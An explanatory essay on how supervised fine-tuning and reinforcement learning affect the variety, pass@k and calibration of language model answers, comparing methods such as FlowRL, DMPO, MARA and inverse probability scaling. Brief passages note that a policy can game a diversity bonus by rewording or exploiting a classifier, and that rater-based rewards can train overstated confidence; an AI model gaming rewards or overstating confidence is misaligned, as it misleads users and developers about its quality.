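*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for a single answer using the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, which differ in method, wording and even punctuation, and any one earns full marks. A model can win a gold medal without matching how often experts write each solution. On this view, the expert answers in SFT are only a way to learn to answer well, and developers should judge the model by whether it earns about as much reward as the expert.

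Matching the expert's distribution can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts and every answer to every prompt is acceptable. Any model then earns full reward without seeing an example, but no finite set of examples is enough to learn how often the expert gives each answer to the remaining prompts. The proof allows her habits on one prompt to be unrelated to her habits on the next. Real writers are more predictable, so the result is better evidence that matching is unnecessary for answering well than that it is impossible in practice.

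Maximum likelihood can also produce a model that answers badly. Suppose a model is asked for a cat name, and one of two lists contains the acceptable names, but the developer doesn't know which. The first list has 100 names, the second has 101, and only Smoky is on both. Every answer in the training data is Smoky. The developer fits a model that must spread its answers evenly over one of the lists, and maximum likelihood chooses the shorter list because it gives Smoky a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. If the longer list is the right one, the model's answers are acceptable 1% of the time, although always answering Smoky would be acceptable whichever list was right. A more flexible model would learn to say Smoky here, but Joshi and colleagues show that flexible models can fail in a similar way on new prompts.

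Their own method starts with a set of candidate rules for which answers are correct, each with a weight of 1. For each prompt, the program gives the answer for which the rules that accept it have the greatest total weight. It then sees one correct answer from the expert, but never learns whether its own was correct. It deletes every rule that rejects the expert's answer, and doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the program's.

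The total weight never rises, because the program's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the expert's. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total. With 1,000 candidate rules, the program makes at most nine mistakes, however many correct answers each prompt has. This result shows how much data the problem requires, but it doesn't give a practical way to train a language model, because nobody could list every candidate rule for judging essays.

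### Ideas and simulated people

For creative requests, the case for variety is simple: ten copies of the best story idea are worth little more than one.

Simulated surveys also need varied answers, because the distribution of answers should match the population's. Researchers could describe a different person in each prompt, with an age, a job and a town, so that answers vary across prompts even if the model gives only one answer to each. This works only to the extent that the descriptions predict people's opinions. If people who fit the same description split 60/40 on a question, the model will give them all the same answer, so the simulated population will be too uniform within groups and may be too divided between them.

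### Several attempts at one problem

A program can check a formal proof, or a piece of code that comes with tests. A user can then sample many attempts and keep one that passes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another problem a tenth of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. The last four columns show averages over the two problems.

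| | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@3 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| After training | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is better for one or two attempts and worse for three or more. The ranking changes because raising p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, has diminishing returns for pass@k when k > 1. A small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For 16 attempts, this rate is about 6,700 times as high at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.5. For one attempt, it is the same at both values.

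A policy that always gives the same correct answer to each problem has a pass@k of 1 for every k, so pass@k does not measure variety as such. Pass@k falls when training removes nearly all the correct answers to some problem. The reward objective does not favour this, since a policy that solves every problem earns the most reward. It can still happen, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt and because the samples drawn in training seldom include a correct answer to a hard problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 43% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

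Distribution fitting can lower pass@k too. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Pass@1 kept improving with longer training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. On school mathematics, Gemma's attempts at each test problem converged on a single line of reasoning.

### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

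Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests with code and with problems that include images showed the same pattern.

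They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. These are its results on 821 problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The early loss is too small to distinguish from noise. Three of the five other algorithms Yue and colleagues tried ended with pass@256 slightly above the starting model's on these problems. Their claim that starting models consistently score higher at large k is therefore too strong for their short training runs, though it fits the longer one.

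The trained model may mostly be choosing among solutions that the starting model could already produce. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model missed, but missed four that the starting model solved. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this test covered only two problems.

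Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's did not restore its pass@k, so sharper token probabilities alone don't explain the loss. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty moves the training target closer to the starting model.

Fitting a model to a stronger model's solutions, called *distillation*, raised pass@k across the whole range of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes the model use existing ones more often.

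### Lucky guesses and wasted updates

One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Another language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model now led its starting model at every k up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva.

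Guessing can't explain the results for code, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the 7-billion-parameter starting model's rarest AIME successes, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could classify. Lucky guesses probably inflate pass@k on AIME, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but argue that the model does learn something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight samples, they estimate its chance of success per sample as 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs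 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The estimate of 1/8 is generous. A problem with a true p of 1% still produces at least one success in eight samples about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%. But their next experiment supports their account. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates could only make wrong answers less likely, because there were no correct answers to reinforce.

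They also found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

### Can sharper steps solve new problems?

The distinction between sharpening old skills and learning new ones is less clear for long solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and the model has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right. It completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.9%. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model completes the chain 12% of the time, and pass@256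 is practically 1. Training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model can now reliably find, within 256 attempts, a solution it almost never found before.

Longer training has given mixed results. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning with prolonged reinforcement learning but acknowledged a loss in pass@k, while another project reported significant gains for k up to 1,024. Pass@256 fell with longer training in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the outcome.

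Whether reinforcement learning sharpens a model may depend on which checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports the usual sharpening when reinforcement learning follows SFT on the same questions, but finds that pass@1 and pass@32 both rise when it starts directly from a pre-training checkpoint. However, 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a crossover, and Yue and colleagues found one in mathematics experiments that also started from pre-trained models.

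By 2026, much of the argument is about whether the limit comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the usual recipe. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. A recipe that added a few worked teacher solutions near the limit of each model's ability raised it by 9.8 points. So the limit can move, but the teacher's solutions may have supplied what reinforcement learning could not.

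*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) takes the sceptical side and concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs rather than the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. The four studies by Yue, Wen, Chen, Cai and their colleagues all used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in much larger ones.

A fall in pass@256 matters more when someone can pick out the one correct attempt. Dang and colleagues note that pass@k equals the success rate of a perfect judge choosing among k attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and checking help most on problems a model solves only occasionally, and recommends that developers report which problems a model no longer solves after training. A user with one attempt and no way to check it should still prefer the model with the higher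 pass@1.

### Probabilities as confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct. Unlike rewarding correct answers, distribution fitting encourages calibration, because log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies.

Suppose a model can't tell apart a large set of multiple-choice questions, and A is correct in 60% of them and B in 40%. Always answering A is right 60% of the time, while sampling answers in proportion to those frequencies is right 52% of the time. Reward training therefore favours always answering A, but the model's probability for A is then 100%, even though A is correct in only 60% of cases. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a calibrated reference model, the target probability for A is 92%, still far above 60%.

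OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report compares the model's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The two matched closely in the pre-trained model, with an average gap of 0.007. After post-training, the gap was 0.074. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

A model that always gives the same answer can still express uncertainty in words. Suppose it adds a stated confidence c to its answer, and the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct and −c² if it is wrong. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

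p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The best stated confidence is c = p, and the best answer is the one with the highest p. In the example, the optimal policy always answers A and says it is 60% sure. The policy has collapsed to one answer, but its stated confidence is still calibrated. Damani and colleagues tested this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy. The method requires checking whether the answer is correct. If the reward comes from raters who can't tell and who prefer a confident tone, training will favour overstated confidence.

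### Can the reward ask for variety?

Critics of the Bayesian reading of RLHF would build the desired variety into the reward rather than rely on the reference model, whose spread of answers may not be the one a user needs. But RLHF normally scores one answer at a time, so the reward can allow variety when several answers tie for best but cannot require it.

Scoring answers together removes this obstacle. Suppose a program draws two names for the grey cat and rewards their mean rating, plus a bonus of 0.2 if they differ. The expected reward is

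Σ pᵢrᵢ + 0.2(1 − Σ pᵢ²),

which is no longer linear in the probabilities. With ratings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, the best policy answers Smoky 37.5% of the time, Ash 62.5% and Misty never. But somebody has to decide what counts as different, or the model can collect the bonus by rewording.

When a program can check the answers, rewarding the best of several attempts avoids that decision. In the multiple-choice example, a model with two independent attempts does best by answering A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its attempts then include the correct answer in 76% of cases, compared with 60% if it always answers A. A model that chooses both attempts together can offer both A and B, so it always includes the correct answer. Joshi and colleagues extend their method by choosing each further answer to satisfy the rules that the earlier answers don't. With three answers per prompt and 1,000 candidate rules,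 the limit on mistakes falls from nine to four.

To coordinate its answers, a model must know which ones it has already given. It can deliberately make ten ideas different if one person asks for them all in the same conversation. But if ten people each send the same prompt asking for one idea, and the model has no record of the other requests, only randomness can make its answers differ.

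## Can a model learn from ratings and still give varied answers?

Developers can train a model on ratings and still get varied answers. They can choose a more spread-out target distribution, change the reward, the training data or the penalty, or use the finished model differently. These methods work best when a program can check whether an answer is good and whether two answers are the same. There is much less evidence that they work for essays and conversation.

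### Choosing the target first

In RLHF with a KL penalty, the target distribution follows from the reward and β. *Generative distributional control* starts with the target instead. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, describe texts by features, such as φ(y) = 1 if a text mentions a woman and 0 if it doesn't. The developer decides what the average of each feature should be over all the model's texts, for example 0.5. Many distributions have the right averages, so they choose the one with the smallest divergence D(p‖p₀) from the reference model:

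p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …).

Suppose a developer wants half of the names for the grey cat to be Ash. With one feature for Ash, λ is log(7/3), or 0.85, and the target is 36% Smoky, 50% Ash and 14% Misty. Smoky and Misty keep their 5:2 ratio from the reference model. At β = 0.1, RLHF would have the same target if the reward were 0.085 for Ash and zero for the other names, but the developer would have to work back from the desired share to find that reward. Khalifa and colleagues' program does this automatically. It samples texts from the reference model, weights each by the exponential above, and adjusts λ until the weighted averages match the desired values.

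The next step is to fit a policy to the target. The program can't sample from the target directly, so it samples from a stand-in distribution q, which starts as the reference model. It then raises the policy's log-probability of each sampled text in proportion to p₀(y) exp(λφ(y))/q(y), which is maximum likelihood on reweighted samples. When the policy gets closer to the target than q, it replaces q.

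The method needs many samples when the desired feature is rare. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to use the word "amazing" in every text. Before training, the word appeared in about one text in 10,000, so a batch of 2,048 texts had only an 18% chance of containing it. They subtracted a baseline to make the updates less noisy, a technique also used with REINFORCE. With batches of 256 texts, the model needed about a million samples before half of its texts contained the word, and it never reached half without the baseline.

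Across six tasks that required every text to meet a condition, distributional control preserved more variety than either REINFORCE or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For conditions of this kind, the target distribution keeps the relative probabilities that the reference model gives to acceptable texts, so it can preserve that model's variety but not add to it.

### Matching rewards in reasoning models

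Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply distribution fitting to mathematics and code. They contrast their method with reward maximisation, but their final target has the form p₀(y) exp(γR(y)), with γ = 15. Apart from a rescaling of the rewards, this is the target of RLHF with β = 1/15. What differs is how they fit it. A small extra network estimates log Z for each prompt, and the program minimises the squared error

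(log Z + log p(y) − log p₀(y) − γR(y))².

The error is zero for every answer when the policy equals the target. In practice, the program also standardises the rewards within each group of samples and divides each answer's log-probabilities by its length.

With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.3% for GRPO and 43.3% for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, GRPO 32.5% and PPO 32.0%. At both sizes, FlowRL scored lower than GRPO and PPO on one benchmark, AMC 2023. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of the solutions to AIME problems, and FlowRL's score was nearly twice PPO's.

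These results don't show that the target distribution caused the gains, because FlowRL also corrects for training on answers from an earlier version of the policy. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues propose distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a term to GRPO. Within each sampled group of answers, this term compares each answer's share under the policy with a target share. The policy share is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token, and the target share is proportional to exp(R/α), where R is the answer's reward. Li and colleagues recommend α near 1 in their main text, but their list of experimental settings gives α = 1/15, which concentrates the target much more on the highest-reward answers.

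DMPO's advantage on optimisation problems grew when the models could make several attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, solution quality reached 58.3%, against 51.9% for GRPO. A score over many attempts is better evidence of variety than a score on single attempts, although a model with better individual answers would also score higher. A model trained with the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the visual problems, about the same as GRPO, so the gain came from combining the two. Adding the matching term raised the time per training step from 109 to 125 seconds.

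DMPO and FlowRL both divide log-probabilities by length so that long answers don't destabilise training, but this changes the target. If two 400-token answers have rewards that differ by 0.1, then with α = 1/15, DMPO's target shares for them differ by a factor of exp(1.5), or 4.5. To match those shares, the policy's log-probability per token must differ by 1.5, so the log-probability of the whole answer must differ by 600. One answer would then be e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. Li and colleagues claim that a policy that matched the shares perfectly would sample answers in proportion to exp(R/α), but dividing by length makes this false. FlowRL's exponent grows with length in the same way.

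Real training stops far short of such extremes, but when rewards differ, the exact solutions are still narrower than the methods' descriptions suggest. If two answers have the same reward and length, DMPO's target makes them equally likely, while FlowRL's target keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model.

### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues keep ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and change the reward so that its target covers all the good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold τ for what counts as good. It also needs an *anchor* z, usually the good answer that is most likely under the reference model. The new reward is

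R̄(y) = R(y) if R(y) < τ,

R̄(y) = R(z) + β[log p₀(z) − log p₀(y)] if R(y) ≥ τ.

For any good answer, putting R̄ into the target formula cancels p₀(y) and leaves p₀(z) exp(R(z)/β). This doesn't depend on y, so all good answers are equally likely.

For the grey cat, let τ = 0.7 and β = 0.1. Smoky and Ash both meet the threshold, and Smoky is the anchor because its reference probability is higher. Smoky's reward stays at 0.7 and Misty's at 0.5. Ash's reward falls to 0.7 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or 0.751, because MARA does not count differences in quality above the threshold. The target gives Smoky and Ash about 49% each and Misty 3%.

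The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold. At τ = 0.5, each of the three names would get a third, and the mean rating would fall to 0.667, below the mean for the writers' own names. Small errors in a score can also change the result. If Smoky were rated 0.69 instead of 0.70, it would miss the 0.7 threshold, and at β = 0.01 its share would drop from 50% to about 0.003%.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. No fixed score marks a good chat answer, so they suggest setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. MARA averaged 4.62 functionally distinct answers per prompt with a forward KL penalty and 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty, compared with 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the starting model. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward KL result suggests a real gain. Both versions of MARA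 also received higher scores than GRPO from a reward model that hadn't been used in training.

On their project website, GX-Chen and colleagues summarise MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. But in the chat experiment, diversity measured by embeddings did not improve: it was 0.186 and 0.193 for the two versions of MARA, 0.193 for GRPO and 0.220 for the starting model. In a search for drug molecules, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the baseline (6,834 compared with 6,569 on one task), but they were not more varied in their broad chemical structure.

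### Dividing the reward by frequency

A policy learns most from the answers it already gives most often. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect with *inverse probability scaling*, which divides an answer's reward by its share of the sampled group:

new reward = R(y) / max(share of y in the group, ε).

The constant ε stops very rare answers from getting enormous rewards. Suppose the household already has a Misty, and a group of eight samples contains five Smokys, two Ashes and one Misty. Each Smoky earns 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and each Ash earns 1/(2/8) = 4, so the five Smokys together earn 8, as do the two Ashes.

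With exact probabilities instead of group shares, the logit of answer i moves at the rate

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ rₖ.

This is also the gradient of Σ rᵢ log pᵢ, which is the log loss with its sign reversed and rewards in place of the writers' shares. Dividing by frequency therefore turns reward maximisation into distribution fitting. In the solution, each answer's probability is its reward divided by the sum of all rewards, which is the distribution Sinha and colleagues derive.

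The table compares the exact solutions of several methods for the grey cat. Percentages are rounded.

| Method | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the writers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.690 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 37% | 61% | 2% | 0.757 |
| Distributional control, half Ash | 36% | 50% | 14% | 0.721 |
| MARA, τ = 0.7, β = 0.1 | 49% | 49% | 3% | 0.743 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.690 |

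Inverse probability scaling gives Misty more probability than the writers did, and the mean rating is no higher than before training. The method suits rewards of 0 or 1, where wrong answers get nothing. With graded rewards, many poor answers can together get most of the probability. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand poor ones have rewards of 0.01 each, the poor ones get 91% of the probability.

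The result also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 1 to every cat rating changes the shares to 34/36/30. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so developers would have to choose one.

Sinha and colleagues compared their method, inverse probability scaling, with GRPO and FlowRL on a grid where a policy moves step by step and earns a reward for the cell where it stops. The highest rewards lie in several separate regions. On the two-dimensional grid, GRPO and FlowRL ended up mostly in one region. The distance between the policy's distribution and a target distribution proportional to reward was 0.028 for both, and inverse probability scaling reduced it to 0.003. On the four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only about 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

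This measure favours the paper's method, because FlowRL doesn't aim for probabilities proportional to the reward. But the best regions were equally good, so FlowRL still failed to cover them all when it concentrated on one.

They also used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have many valid answers, all of them known. Models trained with inverse probability scaling found 44% to 90% of the valid answers, depending on the puzzle type, compared with 10% to 32% for GRPO. The advantage depended on the settings. On puzzles about cause and effect, models trained with the method found 44% with groups of 16 samples and ε = 0.2, but only 18% with groups of four, little better than GRPO's 16%.

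### Changing the training pairs or the penalty

Lanchantin and colleagues propose Diverse Preference Optimization, which trains a model with DPO but selects the pairs differently. From a pool of sampled answers, it takes the rarest good answer as the winner and the most common bad answer as the loser. If the pool contains the name Smoky six times, Ash three times and Misty once, and Misty is a bad answer because it is already taken, then Ash is the winner and Misty is the loser. If Ash later becomes more common than Smoky, Smoky becomes the winner, but only if developers keep sampling new answers.

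Lanchantin and colleagues report 45.6% more diverse persona attributes and 74.6% more diverse stories, with win rates similar to those of standard methods. The developer has to choose a quality threshold and a measure of rarity. Counting words is enough for short personas but is a crude way to compare stories.

*The Choice of Divergence* improved pass@k with a forward penalty that trains the model to keep producing the starting model's correct answers. Developers can sample these answers once, so they don't have to run the starting model throughout training. The penalty can preserve only solutions that appeared in those samples, so it does little to preserve methods the starting model almost never used.

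### Leaving training alone

The simplest way to get more varied answers from a finished model is to raise the sampling *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A model that matches the RLHF target at β = 0.01 names the grey cat Ash 99.99% of the time. If each name is a single token, a temperature of 10 changes the shares to 27% Smoky, 70% Ash and 3% Misty.

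Such a high temperature would fill longer texts with errors. Suppose a model gives one nonsensical token a probability of 0.1% at each step and a sensible token 99.9%. A text of 100 tokens then has a 90% chance of containing no nonsense. At a temperature of 2, the chance of nonsense at each step rises to 3.1%, and only 4% of texts contain none. Raising the temperature also doesn't favour new ideas over new wording, which may be why matching the starting model's entropy did not restore pass@k in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

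Developers who have saved an earlier version of the model can average its weights with those of the final version:

new weights = w × final weights + (1 − w) × earlier weights.

Dang and colleagues averaged two sets of model weights after fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1, so variety increased without a loss of accuracy. Averaging takes almost no compute, but it requires both sets of weights, and most users of commercial models have access to neither.

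Anyone can change the prompt, however. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers and their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The paper *Verbalized Sampling* introduced this technique and reports that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, with larger gains for more capable models.

The method can work even if the model always gives the same reply. If that reply lists Smoky at 50%, Ash at 30% and Misty at 20%, a program that draws a name using those probabilities reproduces the writers' distribution. But if every user takes the first name, they all get Smoky. The probabilities may also be wrong, because the ones a model writes might not match how often it or anyone else would give each answer. Longer replies also cost more, since the user pays for five jokes to use one.

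### When do two texts count as the same answer?

Methods that reward rare answers need a way to recognise repeats. This is easy for a final number in mathematics or a molecule with a standard chemical formula. But two essays are almost never identical, even when they make the same argument. If inverse probability scaling treated every essay as a separate answer, each would make up the same share of the group, so all the rewards would be multiplied by the same number. GRPO would cancel this number when it standardised the rewards, so the method would have no effect.

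Developers could group essays with a classifier, but the policy could then exploit the classifier's mistakes, for example by rewording an essay so that it lands in a different group. The choice of categories also determines which kind of variety survives. In one of Sinha and colleagues' grid experiments, 35 routes led to one goal and 7 to another. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both goals but still settled on a few routes to each. A developer who wanted varied methods rather than varied final answers would have had to use routes as the categories.

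MARA doesn't need a rule for repeats, but it makes exact texts equally likely rather than the ideas they express. If 100 acceptable sentences suggest Smoky and 10 suggest Ash, the target gives Smoky ten times as much probability. Preference matching had a similar problem with the enormous number of possible texts. MARA's threshold is also harder to set for prose. If the threshold is an upper percentile, some answers count as good even when the whole batch is bad, and a noisy reward model may put equally good answers on opposite sides of it.

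DMPO needs neither a rule for repeats nor a threshold, but Li and colleagues write that it currently relies on exact, verifiable rewards. They leave subjective and learned rewards as an open problem. Distributional control needs a detector for each feature. A list of words is enough to control the proportion of texts about sport, but a developer who wants a range of arguments must first list the arguments.

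### How do the methods compare with one another?

Three groups have tested FlowRL, which makes it the easiest method to check. In the table, "new method" means DMPO for Li and colleagues' tests and inverse probability scaling for Sinha and colleagues' tests. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between rows.

| Test | Tested by | GRPO | FlowRL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Zhu and colleagues | 32.5% | 35.6% | – |
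| Mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Li and colleagues | 42.5% | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| Visual optimisation problems | Li and colleagues | 38.4% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
| Cause-and-effect puzzles | Sinha and colleagues | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction puzzles | Sinha and colleagues | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean puzzles | Sinha and colleagues | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL clearly beat GRPO in its developers' tests, but in the other five tests it did worse than GRPO in three and only slightly better in two. Each group also found its own method the best. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than a rival's, and they choose tests that suit it. The mathematics results also come from different starting models, since Li and colleagues used a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. FlowRL's advantage may therefore be real but limited to certain models and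 settings.

The molecule experiments can't show whether MARA or inverse probability scaling is better, although both papers used the same two reward functions and the same baseline, REINVENT. On one task, REINVENT needed 1,427 reward evaluations to find 100 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, but had found only about one good molecule after 5,000 evaluations in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. The set-ups must have differed in some important way, so a fair comparison would require running both methods in the same set-up.
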